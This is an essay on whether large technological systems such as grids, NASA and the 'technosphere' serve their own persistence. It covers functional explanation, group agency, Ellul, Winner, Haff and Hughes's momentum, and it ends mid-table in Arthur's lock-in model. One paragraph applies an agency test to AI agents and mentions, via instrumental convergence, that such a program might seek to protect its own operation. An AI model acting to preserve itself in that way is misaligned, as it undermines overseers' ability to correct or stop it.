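# Whether large technological systems serve their own persistence over human ends

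## What would it mean for a technological system to serve itself?

A large technological system is a network of machines, organisations, rules and people that works as one. Electric grids, railways, telephone networks and the big online platforms are examples. People build such systems to get something they want, such as light or transport. Over the past century or so, historians, sociologists, philosophers and scientists have argued that big systems come to work for their own continuation and growth, while the people who depend on them adjust. Versions of this claim appear in histories of electrification, studies of bureaucracy, Marxist accounts of capital and, more recently, writing about artificial intelligence. Critics reply that a power station has no interests, and that the phrase "the system serves itself" mostly obscures who gains. Much of the disagreement arises because the phrase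 has at least three meanings that writers tend not to distinguish.

### The grid and the people around it

A grid's machines are its generators, transformers, lines and meters. Its other parts are the companies that run the machines, the banks that lent the money, the agencies that set prices and the schools that train the engineers. The historian Thomas Hughes made the case for studying all of this as one system in *Networks of Power* (1983), which covers electrification from 1880 to 1930. As the essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* recounts, Chicago and Berlin ended up with a few large power stations near the centre, while London had a multitude of small ones scattered across the metropolis. Hughes put the difference down to things like municipal jurisdiction and the interests of large customers. Someone who left the town councils out of the picture could not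 explain why London's wires ran where they did. (Hughes also gave the name "momentum" to the resistance to change that a mature system builds up.)

Persistence means a system's continued existence and operation, which is distinct from growth. A grid in a shrinking region can run for decades without adding a customer, and a utility that borrows heavily to expand can go bankrupt. It also matters whether the company or its equipment persists. When one utility buys another, a company disappears, but the lines it owned keep carrying current.

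Human ends are what the people affected by a system want, or would endorse on reflection. These people want different things. With an electric utility, households want cheap and reliable power, line workers want good wages and safe conditions, and shareholders want a return. Someone living downwind of a coal plant wants clean air and may not be a customer. If the utility skimps on filters to pay a dividend, it favors its owners over the people downwind, which is a conflict between groups of people rather than between "the system" and "humanity." Anyone who claims that a system overrides human ends should first say whose ends, and then check that no other group of people benefits.

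### Three readings of "serves itself"

A system's persistence can be a side effect of what it does, rather than the reason it does it. In some dry landscapes, for example, erosion leaves tall pillars of soft rock, each topped by a slab of harder stone. The pillar lasts because the slab keeps the rain off it, but keeping the pillar standing is not why the slab sheds rain. It would shed rain just the same if the runoff were eating away the base.

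The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked readers to imagine a competitive industry in which larger plants produce more cheaply, though no manager knows it. Some firms build bigger plants anyway, perhaps for prestige or to ease tension between managers. These firms undersell the others, which close, until most plants in the industry are large. The advantage of size helped make large plants common, though nobody had it in mind. This is persistence by selection, where a feature is common because systems with it outlasted or outgrew those without it.

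A system can also have persistence as a goal, which means that the system, or people acting for it, represents its continuation as something to secure and acts on that. Suppose a rival offers to buy a company and absorb it, and the directors plan to issue cheap shares to everyone except the bidder, making the purchase ruinously expensive. They see the bid as a threat to the company's independent future and act to remove it. One director may care about the workforce and another about keeping a seat on the board, but both are aiming at the company's survival.

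A single power grid could fit all three descriptions in different respects. It lasts partly because hospitals and homes depend on it. Some of its operating habits may be common because utilities without them failed. Its largest company may employ lobbyists to defeat a rule that would close its plants. The remedies differ too. New directors might accept the takeover, but new managers in Cohen's industry would change very little, because competition would keep closing the small plants. Someone who wanted small plants back would have to change the terms of competition.

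### When usefulness explains something

"Grids keep spare capacity because spare capacity keeps grids going" seems to explain a cause by its own effect. Philosophers call this a functional explanation. They argued at length over such explanations in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in connection with Marxism, whose writers often explained social facts by their usefulness to capitalism.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and sharp critic of explaining behaviour by its benefits, set out the conditions for such explanations in *Further Thoughts on Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory* (1986). They must explain a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event. The consequences of behaviour at one time then sustain similar behaviour later, so no effect has to come before its cause. This requires a feedback loop from the benefit to the behaviour, and Elster wanted anyone offering the explanation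 to show that loop.

Showing that a behaviour benefits someone is not enough to explain it, because the benefit may be an accident or may share a cause with the behaviour. Elster illustrated the shared cause with a case from the historian Paul Veyne. Subjects in the ancient world resigned themselves to being ruled, and they did so in the very unequal societies, where their resignation was most useful to their rulers. On Veyne's account, people in a hopeless position talk themselves into accepting it, so severe inequality both produced the resignation and made it useful, and the rulers' benefit did not explain it. Elster made a similar point about gang wars, which benefit the police, but this benefit explains a gang war only if the police set it up.

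Cohen was more permissive. In a chapter first published in 1978, before Elster's attack, he argued that people often know *that* one thing explains another before they know *how*. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone ignorant of genetics who finds that insect species regularly develop resistance to new pesticides will reasonably conclude that they develop it because it protects them. The regularity supports the conclusion. Similarly, if factories in an industry grow when growth would cut costs, and not otherwise, they plausibly grow because growth would cut costs, even if nobody can yet say whether managers' planning or competition brought it about. Cohen explained a large factory by a fact that held before anyone built it, namely that larger factories would lower costs in that industry, rather than by the savings that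 followed.

He agreed with Elster that usefulness by itself proves nothing, and gave an example. Ten communities are close to falling apart because they lack a religion. A prophet visits all ten. Nine turn him away and perish. The tenth converts because its people like his looks, and it survives. Its need for a religion doesn't explain why it has one.

By 1986 Elster conceded that Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle, but he still had practical objections. He argued that there are often too few cases to establish a regularity (capitalism arose only once, so a law about when it arises has a sample of one), and that researchers would do better to look for the mechanism than to collect more instances. He also distrusted loose appeals to natural selection, because a social institution's environment usually changes too fast for it to adapt.

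These objections are strong for large technological systems, because there are few national grids and engineers copy freely from one to the next, so the cases are not independent. Elster's standard therefore seems safer here: anyone who claims that a system does something because it keeps the system going should describe the loop. Cohen himself describes several possible loops. One is purpose, where somebody knows of the benefit and acts to get it, as the board does. Another is competition, as with the factories. A third is self-deception, where people act for the benefit without fully admitting it. Cohen thought this one fanciful for factory sizes but much more plausible for ideologies.

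Cohen pointed out that under blind competition, the benefits of growth do not explain why any particular firm grew. They explain only why the industry as a whole changed. His example of ten communities can be read the same way. The need for religion does not explain why the tenth community converted, but it does explain why every surviving community is religious, since the nine that did not convert died out. So a claim about selection can be true even if nobody at the firm ever thought about survival.

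### Which groups can have goals

Only something that can have goals can aim to persist. Elster objected to Marxist talk about the needs of capital on this ground, writing that "capital is not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". He thought "capital" was shorthand for a large number of individual capitalists. One could say the same of "the grid" or "the technosphere", the geologist Peter Haff's name for the world's interlinked technology, including the people who are part of it.

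Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains when this objection does not apply to a group. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on the two together. A group is an agent if its organisation enables it to do all of this. The difficult part is keeping the group's views consistent, because simple voting does not guarantee consistency.

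Suppose the three directors of a company agree that they should resist a takeover bid only if the price is too low and the company can manage alone. Anna thinks both things are true, so she would resist. Ben thinks the price is too low but the company cannot manage alone. Carla thinks the company could manage alone but the price is fair. A majority therefore thinks the price is too low, and a majority thinks the company can manage alone, but Ben and Carla, also a majority, are against resisting. If the board votes on all three questions, its positions will be inconsistent. If its rule is that the votes on price and on managing alone decide the matter, it will fight the takeover even though most of its members would rather sell.

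That is why List and Pettit thought that a group's attitudes can be real and still differ from a count of its members' views. Not every firm has such attitudes. Elster remarked that the decisions of firms and trade unions may result from internal bargaining that fails ordinary standards of rationality, and a company that reverses itself every few months is a poor candidate for an agent. Many utilities, regulators and ministries still seem to qualify, but a grid as a whole does not, because it has no procedure by which its utilities, turbine makers, regulators and customers could reach a single view and act on it. So it can be literally true that a utility is trying to survive, but saying the same of a grid is at best shorthand for a claim about its parts.

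### Is a system's purpose what it does?

A well-known shortcut is the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which admirers shorten to POSIWID. It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he described waiting for a car repair while the manufacturer moved spare parts between garages. The company may have been trying to tie up less money in stock, but Beer saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He knew this sounded absurd, but the absurdity supported his view that a system's purpose is something an observer attributes to it. Quality Digest quotes him as saying, in effect, that a good observer bases that attribution on the system's actions. In *Systems* (2024), the technology writer Anil Dash applies the maxim by advising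 readers to start by assuming that a system's results are exactly what somebody designed it to produce.

If Beer was right that a system's purpose is what it does, then whether systems serve themselves is almost too easy to answer. Big systems last, so lasting is one of their purposes.

Scott Alexander criticized Beer's maxim in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By that maxim, he wrote, a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and New York runs its buses to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone but often fails because cancer is hard to cure. The bus system exists to move people, and the gas is an unwanted by-product. The word "purpose" loses most of its use if its definition can't distinguish a system's aims from its failures and side effects.

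Many readers disagreed, and Alexander replied in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence of the slogan was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider whether it is succeeding at an unstated one. Alexander agreed that this was worth considering, but objected that the slogan presents one possible explanation as the only one.

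His better argument concerns prediction. He noted that Iran's intelligence service regularly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. An observer who knows that the service is trying to keep them out can still predict its behaviour well, including that it will question security staff and intercept messages, while one who has to infer its purpose from its results has no basis for predicting it. A system's purpose therefore shows in what it tries to do, even when it fails.

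The systems theorist Donella Meadows held that every system has a purpose, designed or not, and that the best way to find it is to watch how the system behaves. When a reader brought this up, Astral Codex Ten conceded that it makes sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it. Grids fall awkwardly between designed and undesigned systems, since people designed every part of a grid but in most cases nobody designed the whole.

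Beer's maxim seems like good advice about where to look but a bad definition. It is especially unhelpful for identifying self-service, because the rock pillar, the large factory and the embattled company all last, and an observer who records only that cannot tell them apart. Alexander imagined a New York department devoted to emitting carbon dioxide, along whose pipes people sometimes ride motorcycles. Suppose it carried as many passengers as the buses and emitted as much gas. If both organisations were offered a clean engine, the bus system could adopt it and carry on as usual, but the department would have every reason to refuse. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what each would do if circumstances changed.

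### A test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a formal version of this idea, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also reduces the flow of water effectively, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

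Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 plus 0.25 × 0.1), against 30 per cent if it heads left. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10 per cent of the time, and the mouse learns of the change, the odds are reversed and the mouse heads left, which is the evidence that it was pursuing a goal.

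The same method can distinguish final goals, which an agent values for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values as means to something else. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that being in the right-hand square was only an instrumental goal.

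Applied to persistence, the test is whether the system would act differently if its actions affected its survival differently. The pillar would not, because its slab would keep shedding rain even if the runoff undercut the column. The board passes the test, since the directors would drop their plan to issue cheap shares if a court ruled that doing so would hand the company to the bidder. Guaranteeing the jobs, the brand and a fair price to shareholders, whoever ends up owning the company, would then test whether survival is a final goal for the directors. If they stop fighting the takeover, they valued independence as a means to those things. If they fight on, somebody values the company's independence for itself, or values something the guarantee left out, such as a seat on the board.

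In Cohen's factory example, individual firms fail the test, but the industry passes it over a longer period. If small plants became cheaper, managers who build for prestige would still build big ones. Eventually the big plants would go bankrupt, and the industry would move to smaller plants. Kenton and colleagues found a similar split with thermostats. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, so by their definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The result of the test therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary and how long a period one considers.

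This matters for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions, often many in a row, to bring about some outcome. Kenton and colleagues held that a trained program generally does not meet their definition of an agent, because it no longer adapts, but that the training process does. Yet a trained program that can read about a change in its situation and alter its plans accordingly would seem to meet the same definition without retraining. Such a program might have reason to protect its own operation, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that survival is useful for almost any final goal.

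The test is harder to run on a grid than on a mouse. Investigators can't restructure a national economy to see how its utilities respond, so they have to wait for a change in the law or the market that breaks the link between a practice and the survival of those who follow it, and then see whether the practice stops. The formal method also assumes that the agent knows about the change and responds as well as it can, which is generous for a large organisation. A utility that keeps paying for a defence that no longer protects it may have had another reason for it all along, or may not have noticed the change.

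## Does technology follow ends that nobody chose?

Technology as a whole has no governing body that can aim at its survival, as a company's board can. Several writers have argued that it nevertheless develops in a direction of its own, while people supply the labour and money without choosing where it goes. This idea is usually called autonomous technology. Jacques Ellul, a French law professor and sociologist, put forward a sweeping version in the 1950s. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, turned it into an argument about large organisations in the 1970s, and the geologist Peter Haff has since recast it as a claim about the physics of the planet.

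### Ellul: efficiency decides

Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, which had appeared in French ten years earlier, meant much more than machinery by his central term, "technique". It covers any standardised method for reaching a result, in any field, so long as people judge the method by its efficiency. An assembly line is technique, and so are propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

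1. In field after field, people compare methods by how efficiently they work.
2. The comparison settles which method they adopt, so nobody really chooses it (automatism).
3. New techniques make further techniques possible, and they create problems that people solve with still more technique (self-augmentation).
4. Morality and politics no longer set limits on this process from outside (autonomy).
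5. Technique therefore grows in a direction that nobody intended.

Suppose a hospital compares two ways of scheduling surgery and finds that one gets more patients through the operating theatre each week. In Ellul's view, the manager who approves that method only seems to be making a decision. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) quotes a passage in which Ellul describes the human being as "a device for recording effects and results" and adds that a machine could do the same job.

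Self-augmentation is easiest to see in inventions like the internal combustion engine, which made both the car and the submarine possible. Cars then caused traffic jams, and engineers responded with traffic control. In his last chapter, Ellul used the idea to criticize people who hoped to bring technique back under control. Some wanted "thinking machines" to mediate between human beings and their new surroundings. Others proposed to calculate what people need and make technology serve those needs. He regarded both proposals as more technique, and he expected the second to ignore every need that nobody could measure.

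In Ellul's argument, as Winner reconstructs it, people still have intentions, but they assume that everyone already knows what the ends are and put their effort into finding better means. They still use the words "happiness" and "justice" but no longer base decisions on them. The way people measure success can also change what they aim at. Winner's example is the American college entrance exam, which left out writing because a computer scored it. Many students spent most of their last school year practising for the exam, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would stop requiring writing if the exam didn't require it. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in his foreword to *The Technological Society*, took the lack of any plan to be Ellul's essential point.

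The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which looks like the weakest. Efficiency is output per unit of input, so somebody has to decide which output counts. The hospital could count operations per week or patients alive a year later, and the two measures might favour different schedules. Ellul could reply that managers will count whatever is easiest to count. They often do, but they can also change the measure. The College Board added a compulsory essay to the SAT in 2005, later made it optional, and dropped it in 2021, so each side can cite the case.

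*In and Out of Control*, a philosophical critique of Ellul, separates his account of how techniques spread and multiply from his view that efficiency is their essence, and keeps only the first. On the revised theory, technical change may well feed on itself and escape control, but there is no reason to think it imposes one particular set of values. This seems logically right to me, because a process can be out of control without heading in any particular direction.

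Of the three readings of "serves itself", Ellul needs persistence by selection. Methods become common because they beat their rivals, much as large factories took over Cohen's imaginary industry, except that here people do the sorting themselves. Nothing in the argument requires technique to want anything. (Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with bombs, later argued that competition between whole systems does the sorting.)

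### Winner: ends that fit the means

Winner concentrated on large systems, where he argued that human ends are often adjusted to match the available means. He called this "reverse adaptation." It reverses the usual picture of tool use, in which someone wants something, picks a tool, uses it and checks the result against the original aim.

Winner reasoned that the parts of a large system depend on one another and on things outside it, such as fuel, customers and permits. An interruption can be ruinous because the owners have invested so much in the system. The people who run it therefore plan, which means gaining control over whatever the system depends on. It also depends on what the public wants from it. Voters and customers can change their minds, so managers have the same reason to control them as they have to control an unreliable supplier. Winner concluded that, past a certain size,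 systems tend to shape the purposes that people expect them to serve.

He described several ways this happens. A company can escape the market by buying its suppliers or fixing prices through long contracts. An industry can dominate the agency that regulates it. Organisations can also advertise to create the demand they meet, or publicise a threat or shortage that only their own expansion would solve.

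Winner's best example is NASA, which had put astronauts on the Moon and then needed something else to do. According to Winner, the agency proposed a string of new projects, including a space shuttle, a new kind of short-take-off aircraft, expeditions to other planets and colonies in space. On the tool picture, a country that has finished a job would instead put the tool away or find another use for it. The projects had little in common, but the case for each was that the country should not let its great team of engineers and equipment fall apart. Winner saw similar reasoning in military aviation. The nation may not need a particular bomber, but the manufacturer needs the contract and Seattle needs the manufacturer, so politicians end up treating the bomber as a national need.

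Winner suggested that if society considers a system important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, that purpose will win support whatever its value to society. But NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner, which Winner listed among his similar cases. Keeping a skilled team together can also be good value if the country is likely to need it again. The NASA case is therefore decent evidence that organisations look for missions to suit their equipment, but much weaker evidence that they get them.

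Winner admitted that he had not tested how common reverse adaptation is. He suggested that somebody might work out how much of the federal budget reflects it and how much reflects the ordinary use of tools, but said that this was not his purpose. He also conceded that markets influence which inventions appear, that the patterns he described are not universal, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with them. He wrote that there is still somebody at the wheel of the car, though the relation between car and driver is not what one would expect. His remaining claim is about how often the pattern occurs, which only counting cases could settle.

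Winner often writes that a system "decides" or "seeks" something, while insisting that human beings are present and thinking throughout. His argument requires a system to have persistence as a goal, because finding a new mission to avoid closure means representing closure as a danger. NASA and a power company can do that. "The aerospace system" probably can't if it includes rival manufacturers, the Air Force and the city of Seattle, and neither can a whole power grid. Members of the aerospace system may all want the same contract for different reasons, but this alliance of interests doesn't create a further agent.

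### Haff: a new sphere of the Earth

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, started from geology. The Anthropocene is a name that scientists have proposed for the present age, in which human activity has altered the whole planet. Haff added a new sphere to the familiar ones of air, water, rock and life. His technosphere includes roads, computers, farm soils and governments, along with most of the world's people. He summed up its workings in six rules:

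- **Inaccessibility:** large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts.
- **Impotence:** most people cannot significantly influence the behaviour of large technological systems.
- **Control:** a person cannot control a technological system that has a larger number of behaviours than the person has.
- **Reciprocity:** a person can interact directly only with systems of his or her own size.
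- **Performance:** most people must do at least some tasks that keep the technosphere running.
- **Provision:** the technosphere must provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and function.

The example of a tax ministry helps clarify the rules of inaccessibility and reciprocity. People never meet the ministry itself, which reaches them only through go-betweens such as a clerk or a letter.

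The argument for autonomy rests mostly on the rule of control, which Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, took from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics. Under this rule, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different things that can happen. The technosphere grew piece by piece without an overall design, and it keeps running although nobody understands all of it. It therefore probably has more ways of behaving than its would-be controllers know about or could regulate. Haff concludes that it is effectively autonomous, by which he means "largely beyond human control".

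The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Paul Edwards have long argued about this idea. *Fighting the Technosphere* reports that one of them finds it inspiring and the other finds it regressive. In Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, the side defending the idea uses the power grid as an example. People are born among infrastructure, pay for it all their lives and often work to maintain it. If a large piece of the grid fails, repair crews and automatic equipment restore it, as if the grid were defending itself. If someone switched it off on purpose, the same crews and equipment would respond, and so would the police.

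### Would people's wants explain it?

All this is true of the grid, but it does not show that the grid is autonomous. Hundreds of millions of people want electricity and pay others to supply it, and that alone would lead us to expect engineers to rush to repair a broken line. The fact that no one person can shut the grid down does not mean that people don't control it. Similarly, no single shopper can change the price of wheat, but the price still results from what buyers and sellers do.

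The two explanations predict different outcomes when people stop wanting something. Western Union, which had carried telegrams across the United States since the nineteenth century, sent its last one in 2006, after customers had moved to telephones and email. No large effort to save the service followed. Haff could answer that the technosphere merely replaced a part, as a body replaces cells. That is fair, but it leaves his claim about the whole technosphere without a comparable test, since most of the world's people have never stopped wanting technology in general.

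Winner gives a better reply. "People want electricity" is a good explanation only if the industry that supplies electricity did not create the want. He noticed power companies spending millions to advertise luxury appliances while warning the public about an energy crisis. He also pointed out that a general wish tends to become a wish for something specific. The desire to get around becomes a desire for a car, and then a need for roads and everything else that cars require. People really have these needs, and Winner did not call them false, but they are not independent of the system.

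Critics can object that human needs have always reflected what was available. Winner accepted this but answered that companies now stimulate needs far more deliberately than anyone did before. He did not measure how well this works. One rough test is whether people would still want something if they knew how they came to want it. A household that learned all about its utility's advertising would presumably keep its refrigerator but might give up its heated towel rail. If so, people's own wants explain most of the grid's persistence, and Winner's point applies more to its growth.

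The car is a harder case, because arrangements can trap people even when no one has manipulated them. Someone in a suburb with no shops within walking distance sensibly buys a car, and so do the neighbours, although all of them might have preferred a town built for walking. Each purchase reflects a real want, given the existing streets, but it is very little evidence of which streets the residents would have chosen. This kind of outcome can arise without anyone wanting it, even if technology has no purpose at all.

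### A purpose without an intention

Even if the technosphere is beyond control, it need not serve itself. Haff compares it to the atmosphere and the oceans, which are also largely beyond human control, and few people would say that the weather works for its own continuation. To conclude that the technosphere serves itself, Haff has to add what he calls the rule of agency, which holds that every system has an intrinsic purpose, to ensure its own survival, and that this purpose implies neither consciousness nor intention.

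The rule covers too much. Haff (2018) wrote in section 3.3, *Regulative and constitutive rules*, that his rules apply to all systems, from mobile phones to governments. But a phone that ends up in a drawer after two years does not seem to have been pursuing anything. If every organised system that uses energy has a purpose, the word "purpose" is no more help in identifying systems that serve themselves than it was in Beer's maxim.

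Haff's physics supports persistence only as a side effect, but some of his advice assumes that the technosphere can bargain. He suggests that humans might accept rising energy use in return for the technosphere's "acquiescence" in directing more of the energy to medicine or to removing carbon from the air. A bargain requires parties that can recognise an offer, and his rule of agency does not give the technosphere that ability. Governments and energy companies have it, so anyone who wanted such a deal would have to make it with them.

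In *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*, the historian of science Jürgen Renn accepts much of Haff's description, including that the technosphere organises itself and that most people can hardly influence large systems. But the structures that hold it together can change gradually or collapse, so he thinks its future is still open. He attributes the bleakness of Haff's account to a method borrowed from physics that describes only collective behaviour, as one might describe motorway traffic by the density of cars and ignore each individual car. That works well for predicting jams, but it leaves out the people who decide where to build the motorway. Renn prefers the word "ergosphere", from the Greek for work, because it keeps human labour and politics in the description.

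### Bicycles and boilers

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged an assumption that Ellul's automatism requires, that one design is the most efficient. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they proposed studying a technology by asking which groups cared about it and what problem each group wanted it to solve. Their main example was the bicycle.

In the 1870s the standard bicycle had an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous. Many women and older riders wanted a bicycle they would not fall off, so for them it was a failure. The air-filled tyre was first introduced to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists hardly minded. They adopted it after it started winning races, and from then on it was a solution to the problem of speed. By the end of the century the low bicycle with air tyres had become the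 normal one. Pinch and Bijker thought a design counts as "working" because the relevant groups have come to agree on it, so they rejected the assumption, easy to make in hindsight, that the low bicycle had always been the efficient choice.

This is a strong objection to Ellul. If people have to settle what a bicycle is for before anyone can say which bicycle is best, then the comparison of methods is not automatic. The objection is less damaging to Winner, because most of the systems he discusses are mature. The early contest over them has ended, and they have acquired what Hughes called momentum.

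The philosopher Andrew Feenberg extended the objection to politics. He agreed with Ellul that technology is not neutral and shapes how people live, but he denied that it has to take its present form. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argued that several designs will usually work well enough, and that social interests determine which one is adopted. People other than the owners and engineers who usually decide can therefore push for a different design. One of his cases is the American steamboat. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of passengers, and Congress took decades, until 1852, to impose effective rules. Engineers then made safety a standard part of boiler design, and hardly anyone today would consider it a sacrifice of efficiency.

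Another of Feenberg's cases is Minitel, a network of small terminals that the French telephone authority gave to households in the 1980s. Officials had planned it mainly for looking up information, but users began chatting with strangers on it, and messaging became a large part of the traffic. Users had changed the network's purpose, although the telephone authority earned money from their messages and so had good reason to allow the change. The network closed in 2012, after most of its users had moved to the internet.

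A different challenge to the autonomy thesis concerns who gains from technology. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, contrasts the view of technology as humanity's strategy towards nature with the view that it is a strategy of some humans over others. If the second view is right, some of the ends that nobody seems to have chosen were chosen by somebody else. For example, a motorway that a commuter never wanted may exist because a property developer wanted it.

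### How far Ellul and Winner give way

In *The Technological System* (1980), Ellul conceded that no technology, however autonomous, can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context, and that without the right conditions it will come to nothing. He also mocked authors who treated laboratory experiments as if they were already part of everyday life and who forgot about cost and moral resistance. His earlier book, *The Technological Society*, had left less room for that concession. He had reason to be careful, because the earlier book ended with predictions for the year 2000 by American and Russian scientists, whose qualifications he called beyond dispute. They expected wholly synthetic food, routine trips to the Moon and a ban on natural reproduction, and none of this had happened by 2000.

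If politics and moral resistance can stop a technology, as Ellul conceded, then efficiency is not the only criterion, and the fourth premise of his argument is false as it stands. He still held that the system as a whole escapes control. He was scathing about Charles Reich, an American writer who thought that a change in people's consciousness would be enough to control technology. Ellul's objection seems good against Reich, but Feenberg was not relying on consciousness. In his steamboat example, passengers got safer boilers through an act of Congress, which inspectors enforced.

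In his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner replied to the sociologists that they studied how a device came about but showed little interest in what it then did to people's lives. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, since a study of the groups that argued over a design will miss those who never had a say, and they may be the ones who have to live with it. This is a fair point against Pinch and Bijker, but it mostly doesn't apply to Feenberg, who wrote about outsiders forcing their way in. Winner and Feenberg were not very far apart by then. In 1977 Winner had already complained that the public can discuss a technology's uses only after experts have settled its structure, and he wanted the structure itself open to political dispute. They differ mainly on how often such disputes succeed.

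Feenberg's examples each concern a single device or network, whereas Ellul and Haff make claims about technology as a whole. The closest thing to a worldwide redesign is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It counts against the idea that nobody can steer technology on that scale. But governments changed only a means and left people's ends alone. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and no household had to give up its refrigerator, which would have been much harder to achieve.

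## What makes a large system hard to stop or redirect?

Hughes traced a large system's momentum to the invested money, skills, rules and interests that surround it. If the Montreal Protocol had required households to give up their refrigerators, for example, power companies, appliance makers, supermarkets and repair firms would have resisted too, because they all have money or careers tied up in keeping food cold. Hughes used momentum to explain why people who could have built a system in several ways find it so hard to change a few decades later.

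### How American electricity gained momentum

Hughes divided the life of a large system into phases that can overlap, as summarised in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018). Inventors develop a product and find engineers and backers for it. Others transfer it to new places, and its builders extend its reach and capacity. As the system matures, it gains momentum, and earlier decisions close off later choices. It also takes on a style that reflects local geography, law and culture.

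Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. Its direct current could not travel far, so he expected cities to need small stations at regular intervals. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how large stations replaced that plan. Alternating current could travel long distances, and steam turbines made large stations cheaper to run than small ones. Tripling the circumference of a steam pipe, for example, lets nine times as much steam through. When Samuel Insull took over a small Chicago company in 1892, the city had about twenty electricity suppliers. By 1907 he had merged them into a virtual monopoly. His firm installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1972 American utilities were buying 1,300-megawatt units. The inflation-adjusted household price of a kilowatt-hour fell from 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents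 in 1970.

Falling prices explain why people bought electricity but only partly explain why the industry kept building in the same way. To explain the rest, Hirsh and Sovacool look at who had come to depend on the industry. Bankers earned money by lending to utilities, and equipment makers grew as the utilities did. MIT and Cornell set up degree programmes to train engineers for the industry.

Regulation, too, made electric utilities harder to stop or redirect. Insull argued for it as early as 1898. A state commission that guaranteed a utility's income made lending to it safer, so the utility could borrow more cheaply. Regulation also protected utilities from cities that wanted to take them over. The commissions had small budgets and faced well-paid lawyers, so they rarely constrained the managers.

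Skills are probably the least visible source of momentum. Hughes distinguished conservative inventions, which improve an existing system, from radical ones, which need a new system around them. Engineers who have spent their careers on large turbines mostly produce conservative inventions. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes described an inventor at a large corporation whose managers encouraged him to leave, and the corporation then paid for his workshop, because they wanted to free him from the company's habits.

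Hughes had first used the idea in 1969, to explain a darker case. During the First World War, chemists at the German firm BASF mastered high-pressure processes, and afterwards they looked for new uses for them. They began making petrol from coal, and the company, by then part of IG Farben, built a huge plant for it at Leuna. The Depression ruined the market, and in December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply Hitler's government. The plant gave the directors a strong reason to want a customer, much as NASA's idle engineers gave the agency a reason to want a mission, but it did not force anyone to sign. Hughes's early wording suggested that an outside force had pushed the company along. He later dropped this and insisted that systems with momentum are not autonomous.

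### Between determinism and social construction

Technological determinism is the belief that technology causes social change and that society has little effect on technology. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) argues against this belief, using London's electricity supply as an example. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity at home and another at work. Power cost more there than in Chicago, and people used less of it. British engineers were as well trained as American ones and could buy the same machines. The difference came from laws Parliament had passed from 1882 onward, which kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, some of them medieval parishes.

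London's history fits Pinch and Bijker's social construction approach, but that approach works best for a system's early years. An American legislature in 1960 had as much legal power as Parliament had in 1882, but it faced thousands of power stations, the debts on them and a profession that knew how to run them. Hughes therefore argued that society has more influence on a system than the system has on society at first, and that this reverses as the system matures. In his view, determinism and social construction each describe part of a system's life, and momentum describes the passage from one to the other.

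London's patchwork also shows that momentum does not always lead to larger machines. Dozens of small utilities and their local councils had an interest in keeping the existing boundaries. Parliament did not set up a board to build a national grid until 1926, forty-four years after the first of those laws.

### Sensible choices with a bad result

Hughes worked from historical cases, while the economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple model to show how a market can get stuck with one technology even if nobody in it has power or a vested interest. His key assumption was increasing returns, which here means a technology gets better as more people adopt it. For example, its makers learn from experience and more shops stock the parts.

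Arthur's simplest case has two technologies, A and B, and a line of identical people who each choose one. Suppose the benefit to the next adopter depends on how many people have already adopted that technology, as follows:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

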